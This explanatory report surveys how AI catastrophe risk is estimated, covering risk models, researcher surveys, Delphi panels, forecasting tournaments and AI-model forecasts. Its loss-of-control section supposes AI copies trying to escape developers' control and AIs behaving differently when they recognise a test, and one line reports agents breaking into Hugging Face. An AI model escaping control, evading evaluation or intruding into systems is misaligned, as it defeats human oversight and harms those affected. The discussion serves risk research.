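The breach is perhaps more informative about which scenarios are missing. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker, from an amateur to a state agency. Experts had suggested the kind of case where an AI agent acts without a human attacker, but the selection rules tended to exclude such cases, and better estimates for the nine scenarios would not have covered them.

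### Can the method work for loss of control?

After applying its method to biological and other weapons, SaferAI plans to apply it to loss of control. Some of the method should carry over, because an analyst can still choose scenarios, divide them into steps and ask how the probability of each step depends on what an AI can do. For example, a benchmark might measure whether an AI can copy itself to another computer, and experts could then judge how likely the AI would be to escape from a company's systems if it tried.

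The baseline for crimes such as fraud, which people commit without AI, doesn't carry over to loss of control. The risk of losing control of an AI is zero without AI, so all of it is uplift. This makes the baseline easy to subtract, but it also removes the most reliable numbers from the model. In the ransomware scenario, experts began with past attacks and estimated how AI would change them. For loss of control, they would have to estimate the probabilities themselves, mostly without past cases to start from.

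The number of attackers and attempts also needs a replacement. An analyst might count copies of an AI system instead, but copies of one system don't make decisions independently, as separate criminals do. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of trying to escape human control. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy tries. If all the copies share the same goals and would behave in the same way, the chance is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 would try at once. Both cases average one attempt, so an analyst who knows only the average can't distinguish a likely attempt by a few copies from an unlikely attempt by all of them.

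Loss of control also requires the AI to have some tendency to act against its developers' wishes, whereas in the cyber models criminals have the motive and the AI provides some of the skill. Benchmarks of skill don't measure that tendency. Researchers can test for it, but an AI that recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere. A high score for the relevant skills would show that the AI could escape, but researchers would still have to rely almost entirely on judgement to estimate how likely it is to try.

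## What do experts, forecasters and AI models estimate?

When analysts have no data for a step in a risk model, such as an AI system's tendency to resist control, they need someone to estimate a probability. Researchers can ask for these estimates one step at a time, as SaferAI does, or ask directly how likely a catastrophe is. They have asked versions of the direct question to thousands of AI researchers, to forecasters with good records and, most recently, to AI models. The answers range from well under 1% to more than 20%. Much of that range arises because the questions specify different amounts of harm, deadlines and assumptions about safeguards.

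### Four ways of asking

People who answer an ordinary survey see only the questions. They usually answer once and alone, and nobody tells them if they misread a question. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI causes a $10 billion blackout by 2030 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. An ordinary survey would end with those answers, which have a median of 5% and a mean of 11.6%.

In a Delphi study, the organisers would then send everyone the five answers and the reasons for them, without names. The expert who said 40% might realise she had counted any blackout at a company that uses AI, while the others had counted only blackouts that AI caused. She lowers her answer to 12%. The expert who said 1% reads about a near miss he hadn't known about and raises his to 3%. The median is still 5%, but the mean falls to 6.4% and the range is much narrower.

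Saeri and colleagues, who ran the MIT Delphi study, describe misunderstandings like hers as a source of artificial disagreement, which the rounds help to remove. Anonymity also makes it harder for experts to defer to the most senior person. Experts can still move towards the majority view just because most of the group holds it, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the group is right.

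In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss their estimates and then revise them. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss their reasons and evidence. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. SaferAI's ransomware exercise followed much the same pattern, with a meeting between two rounds of estimates. Talking clears up confusion faster than written comments do, but it gives confident speakers some of the influence that a Delphi study takes away.

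A forecasting tournament has exact rules for deciding the outcome of each question, and the organisers score the forecasters once the outcome is known. Forecasters can usually change their predictions until a question closes, and many tournaments let them debate in teams.

| Method | What participants see | How they discuss | When they revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | The questions | They don't | They don't |
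| Delphi study | Other people's answers and reasons, without names | In writing | In each new round |
| IDEA protocol | Other people's estimates, without names | In conversation, with a facilitator | Once, in private |
| Forecasting tournament | Often other people's forecasts and arguments | Often in teams | Until the question closes |

Forecasts can't be usefully scored for an event that may happen in 2100, or for one that nobody would survive. Organisers sometimes get around this by asking people to predict other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when it asked how fast AI will progress. As a reader's comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The Institute first reported this as a plain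 probability and later corrected the wording, because the two can differ. An expert who was certain that the panel would split 23 to 77 would also answer 23%, even if she saw no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid".

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked some of them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version, out of 2,778 in the whole survey. Others answered differently worded versions. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart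 found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among respondents who were pessimistic on balance, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes a probability of 5% or more.

AI Impacts collected its latest survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, describes the sample in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least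 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 25th and 75th percentiles of researchers' risk estimates as 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The researchers do disagree on the number, but most of them reject the view that the risk is too small to think about, since even an estimate of 1% means a 1 in 100 chance of losing everything.

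The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of the answers changes. AI Impacts also drew a new sample each time, so some of the change may reflect who replied. The answers are also older than their publication date suggests: they date from December 2024, so they don't reflect the AI systems and incidents of the next 21 months.

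With a 10% response rate, who chose to reply matters a great deal. Suppose 35% of the invited researchers would have given at least a 10% chance, and that they were twice as likely to reply as the rest. They would then make up about 52% of the replies, close to the 51% that AI Impacts found. This doesn't show that such a bias exists, and it could equally run the other way. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where it looked for people to invite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It's unclear how that would affect the risk figure, because someone who expects very powerful AI may also expect it to be more dangerous.

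*Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a public event at Harvard whose audience is an extreme case of selection. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are an unusual group, but the adapted question also added the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey.

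A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and spend more time worrying about a smaller harm that is already happening. Of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, while only 46% felt that way about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

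In early November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey was almost certainly by the online publication Cybernews. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted slower progress and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, which together match Sandle's "more than half".

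More than four in ten of these researchers put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. Even if Cybernews had chosen the 103 researchers at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with AI Impacts' 51%.

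Cybernews also asked whether an AI that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 30.4% called this "very plausible" and another 33.3% called it "somewhat plausible". These answers can't go into a risk calculation, because one person might call a 5% chance plausible and another might require 50%.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet gave respondents more freedom in how they answered when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that people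 know far too little to make an estimate. In a survey that accepts only numbers, this third group would have to invent a figure or leave the question blank, and the median wouldn't show how many did either.

### The 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to collect forecasts that went beyond first impressions. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as good forecasts.

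Saeri and colleagues summarise the tournament's result as roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the median for the AI experts alone. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, and the gap barely narrowed after months of argument. Both numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

LEAP, the Institute's current project, surveys the same experts repeatedly, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in the sample. In wave 9, in May and June 2026, the experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, they gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Dividing the AI figures by the any-cause figures suggests that AI accounts for about half the total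 risk, but this is only a rough guide because the typical answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The share is higher if AI advances quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts who assumed rapid progress attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. They also thought a deadly AI catastrophe was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both attributed this to governments and the public having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

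Because of this fivefold difference, every overall estimate implicitly depends on a forecast of AI progress. Suppose only the slow and rapid worlds are possible, with risks of 1% and 5%. An expert who gives the rapid world a 20% chance has an overall estimate of 1.8%. If she raises that chance to 60% after seeing a new AI system, her estimate rises to 3.4%, even though she thinks each world is as dangerous as before.

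### The MIT Delphi study

The MIT panel assessed many risks separately. Its 272 members came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In three rounds in late 2025, they considered each risk within their expertise and divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the probabilities given to the top level, "catastrophic".

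With no additional safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Dangerous capabilities ranked first at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, the centralization of power at 18%, competition between developers or states at 16.6%, and false information at 12.8%. These five risks had the highest average severity.

The experts lowered all their estimates when they assumed cost-effective safeguards, but some fell more than others. The estimate for competition fell by about ten percentage points to 7%, while the one for centralization of power fell only to 11%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the risks whose estimates fell furthest are easier to reduce or simply had higher estimates to begin with.

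The study gives a 95% confidence interval for each average. The intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap so much that the order of the top two means very little. The interval for false information starts at 8.9%, below the 10% line. These intervals measure how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies, and say small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across the 10% line.

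It is tempting to combine the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, if an unsafe system got out because of a race between companies, the same disaster might count under both competition and dangerous capabilities. The study took its 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, so one attack can fall under several of them. At the other extreme, if every catastrophe the panel had in mind were a case of dangerous capabilities, the combined chance would be 21.5%. The study's figures are compatible with either answer and with anything in between.

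The risks that most concerned the experts weren't always those they rated most severe. When all 272 could choose three top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked 20th by severity. Unlike the severity ratings, this vote included people without specific expertise in the risk, so it may partly reflect which dangers are most familiar.

### AI models as forecasters

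In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains the method. The Institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with at most one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each model forecasts the same events, and the Institute reports the median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts.

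On 10 September, the models' median estimate of the chance that AI will be the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 estimate is close to the LEAP experts' 0.3%, but the 2050 estimate is three times their 2%.

When the totals are converted into yearly rates, the two groups differ most between 2031 and 2050, when the AI models' figures imply an average risk of about 0.29% a year and the experts' imply about 0.09%. After 2050, the rates fall to about 0.14% for the models and 0.06% for the experts. Both sets of estimates therefore put the highest yearly risk in the two decades after 2030.

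The four models' forecasts for 2050 had a median of 6% but ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the middle two forecasts average 6%, neither can be below 4.5%, so three models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was far below them. On this question, Opus 5 was closer to the human experts than to the other models. With only four forecasts, replacing one model could change the median noticeably even if nothing in the world had changed.

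AI models don't get tired, so the Institute can ask them about many more events, deadlines and levels of harm than it could ask people, and repeat the questions whenever there is news. It also asks how the risk depends on AI progress. The models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a higher score, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. An increase of that size would raise the median estimate from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

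The Institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That benchmark has to use questions with known answers, and whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050 is not yet known.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used far more models and a simpler procedure. The researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, five times each, and averaged each model's answers. The models' estimate as a group was 10%.

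This matches the AI researchers' median from December 2024, but the 241 models are not independent sources. Developers train them on much of the same text, which is likely to include articles about the AI Impacts surveys, so many of the models may be repeating a published figure.

### Public statements by individuals

Well-known people in AI often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk about 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, calls the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has said between 10% and 20%, but he also says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

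These people did not all answer the same question, and "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Secondhand reports can add to the confusion. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

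Estimates can also lose their deadlines and conditions when they are repeated. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% for extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave no deadline in the quoted statement. It also attributes to Marcus Williams of OpenAI an estimate of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without that condition, the forecast would be very different. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton agreed in a BBC interview that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. A reader could confuse this with his earlier estimate of 10% to 20%, but the newer one has a much closer deadline.

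A list of such statements isn't a representative sample of expert opinion either, because journalists are more likely to quote 99.99% than 2%, and people with no strong view are less likely to volunteer a number. A statement can show what one person believes and may explain that person's decisions, but an average of the statements would mostly reflect which people get quoted.

### How much do the definitions explain?

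In the table below, "10% killed" means AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, and "extinction or disempowerment" is short for the full AI Impacts wording.

| Study | Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% (AI experts), 0.4% (superforecasters) | The gap between the two groups |
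| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Middle half from 1% to 25% |
| MIT Delphi study | 272 experts, late 2025 | For each of 24 risks, more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, with no added safeguards | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 risks, highest 21.5% | 95% interval for the highest average, 16.9% to 26.4% |
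| LEAP, wave 9 | Experts, May to June 2026 | 10% killed | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | Fivefold difference between slow and rapid AI progress |
| AIRO | Four AI models, September 2026 | 10% killed | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050 |
| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than 40% gave at least 10% | Margin of about ten points on that share |
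| *Large language models* study | 241 AI models, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | Each model gave a 90% interval for its own answer |

The most striking gap is between the MIT study and LEAP. Both have a 2030 deadline, but MIT's highest figure is about 70 times LEAP's. However, MIT's death threshold is about 800 times lower, and an event can also qualify without killing anyone, for example by causing a $100 billion loss. The two results would agree if 1 in 70 of the catastrophes the MIT experts had in mind killed a tenth of humanity. That share seems quite plausible, and may even be too high, because financial and political harms could make up most of the MIT total. MIT's experts also assumed that nobody would add safeguards, and the study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Saeri and colleagues likewise point to the difference in thresholds when they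 compare their results with forecasting tournaments, which gave 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Different definitions could therefore explain all of this gap, but nobody can tell how much of it they do explain, because no group of people answered both questions. AIRO's forecasts come closer to a proper comparison, since the same models produce estimates for several levels of harm, but these levels don't match MIT's. One of them is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, while MIT's threshold is 1 million deaths or $100 billion. AIRO's level thus treats a death as equivalent to $2.2 million in damage, and MIT's treats it as equivalent to $100,000. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic under MIT's definition but fall short of this AIRO level.

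Differences in definition explain less of the gap between AI Impacts and LEAP. Extinction would include the death of 10% of humanity, so by any given date it should be no more likely. Yet the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, while LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance that 10% of humanity would die by 2100. For the two to agree, at least half of the researchers' 10% would have to come from disempowerment without mass deaths, slow declines that don't count as a single catastrophe, or events after 2100. Some researchers may well have been thinking of these. But LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even though they answered about 18 months later, after much worrying news about AI. The two groups, or people who answer a quick survey and people who forecast regularly, probably see the risk differently.

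Definitions explain the least of the gap between LEAP and AIRO, since the Institute used similar questions for both. Timing may matter more. The experts answered in May and June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the AI models answered in September. If the experts' estimates rise in a later wave, news would be a good explanation for part of the difference. If they stay near 2% for 2050, the experts and Opus 5 would still disagree with the other three models.

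## How far can estimates of an event that has never happened be trusted?

LEAP's experts and AIRO's AI models give different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and nobody can yet check which are closer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any such estimate when the outcome is human extinction. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's number isn't enough by itself. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately.

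A forecaster could justify a probability estimate by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record of forecasting other things. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can justify an estimate for extinction caused by AI.

### Past cases and theories

A reference class is the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a rate, and choosing one always involves some judgement. In 2015, for example, no country had ever left the eurozone, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class might give a different rate, but a forecaster could compare them.

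People have suggested estimating the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that the difference from the Greek case is one of degree, but think it is large enough to make the estimates useless for policy.

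A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small ones. These show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so scientists can extrapolate to the large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate the energy needed to fill the sky with enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable relationship connects small AI accidents to extinction. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much shakier than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

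A commenter on the essay argues that AI risk is harder to separate from its safeguards than asteroid risk is. People don't affect whether an asteroid is heading for Earth, so an analyst can estimate the danger first and the benefit of deflecting it afterwards. With AI, people create both the danger and the protection, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is hard to say what "the risk without safeguards" would mean. Asking for separate estimates under stated policies, as the MIT Delphi study did, reduces this problem, but only if everyone imagines the same policies.

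The asteroid calculation is a very different kind of estimate from a quick guess. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed ten methods that researchers had used to quantify threats to humanity's existence, and compared their merits using an informal hierarchy of evidence. In a reply published the same year, Baum found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. If he is right, a one-question survey is more open to this criticism than a detailed model, although more work on a model can't supply data on an event that has never happened. Baum also argued that people managing a risk only sometimes need to know its probability.

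### Can a forecaster's record justify the number?

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

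A forecaster's track record may not show whether to trust their estimate, because someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring can't catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion. The numbers are so large because only 1 question in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and exaggerating on those barely worsens her score.

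This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose an organiser instead sets 300 questions about unrelated, very unlikely events, the forecaster gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If 1% were right for all of them, the probability of that would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A few hundred well-chosen questions can expose a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is close to zero. They can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, because in both cases the most likely result is that none of the events happens. The questions would also have to be about other subjects, such as volcanic eruptions or bank failures, so a forecaster who passed would have shown that she can handle small probabilities, but not that she understands AI.

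Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting it. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by commenters, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The logarithmic scoring rule adds an incentive to err on the high side, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites earlier research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

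People can also underestimate the risk. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero and overweight them only when asked to think about the possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor omit reasons for underestimating the risk because they think people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. That may be sensible in a political debate, but it means their list of biases can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

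### The case for giving a number anyway

People who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, usually in words that others can misunderstand. General David Gray, who helped assess the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, came to believe that his imprecise language had contributed to the disaster. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* uses his story to explain why American intelligence agencies later paid for research into better forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015 they supported five university teams in four large geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* reports that evidence from this programme suggests pressing experts for a number produces additional useful information. The project relies on this finding in its work on mass atrocities, which are rare and hard to predict.

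Geopolitical questions resolve within months, so the programme could show that the numerical forecasts were informative. Nobody can yet show that for estimates of extinction risk. People can also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

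Another reply is that doubt about the numbers doesn't favour one policy over another. The essay calls the estimates unreliable, but also claims that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, Aryeh Englander asks how anyone could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. He agrees that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also check that those policies help if the risk is high.

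Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, but they object that these particular probabilities lack support. This objection is strong against anyone who treats 5% as a measurement, and weaker against someone who uses it to state a belief precisely enough for others to challenge. Giving a number also lets that person say how much their estimate has changed after they learn something relevant, such as the result of a test for dangerous capabilities.

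### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, so there is now evidence of how well its participants forecast nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

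| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

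The experts' smaller errors on AI do not show that they understand technology better or that their higher risk estimates deserve more trust, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. This may be a coincidence, since the experts in the two fields were mostly different people, or specialists may generally expect a lot from their own field.

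Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The programs did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

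The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts would help with extinction, because most forecasters might share the same biases. The AI questions illustrate their worry, because both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and averaging removes only errors that point in different directions.

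The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of each long-run risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may reflect better judgement, or it may only mean that practised tournament forecasters, who tended to give low estimates of risk, are better at guessing what others in a tournament will say.

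The poor forecasts of AI progress still matter for risk estimates that depended on slow progress. A superforecaster who gave extinction a low probability in 2022 because she thought capable AI was far away now has a reason to raise her estimate. One who expected capable AI soon but thought people would keep control of it has learned much less, because the resolved questions measured what AI can do, not how it behaves.

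### Percentages and odds

A public survey that accompanied the tournament found that the wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is answering. When the Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller.

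This doesn't show that either version is right. People usually see percentages for events like elections, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and odds for events like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one case and 1 in 10 million in the other. The examples alone may also have lowered the answers. The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggests asking for percentages alongside examples of rare events, and for odds alongside examples of common ones.

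An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If switching to odds reduced the AI experts' 3% estimate only a thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 33,000. The public survey can't settle this, but an inexpensive experiment could, by asking half of a group of experts for percentages and the other half for odds, with the same examples.

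### Two groups that tried to understand each other

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the tournament changed few minds about AI. In April and May 2023, to find out why, the Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for the project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this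 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the Institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

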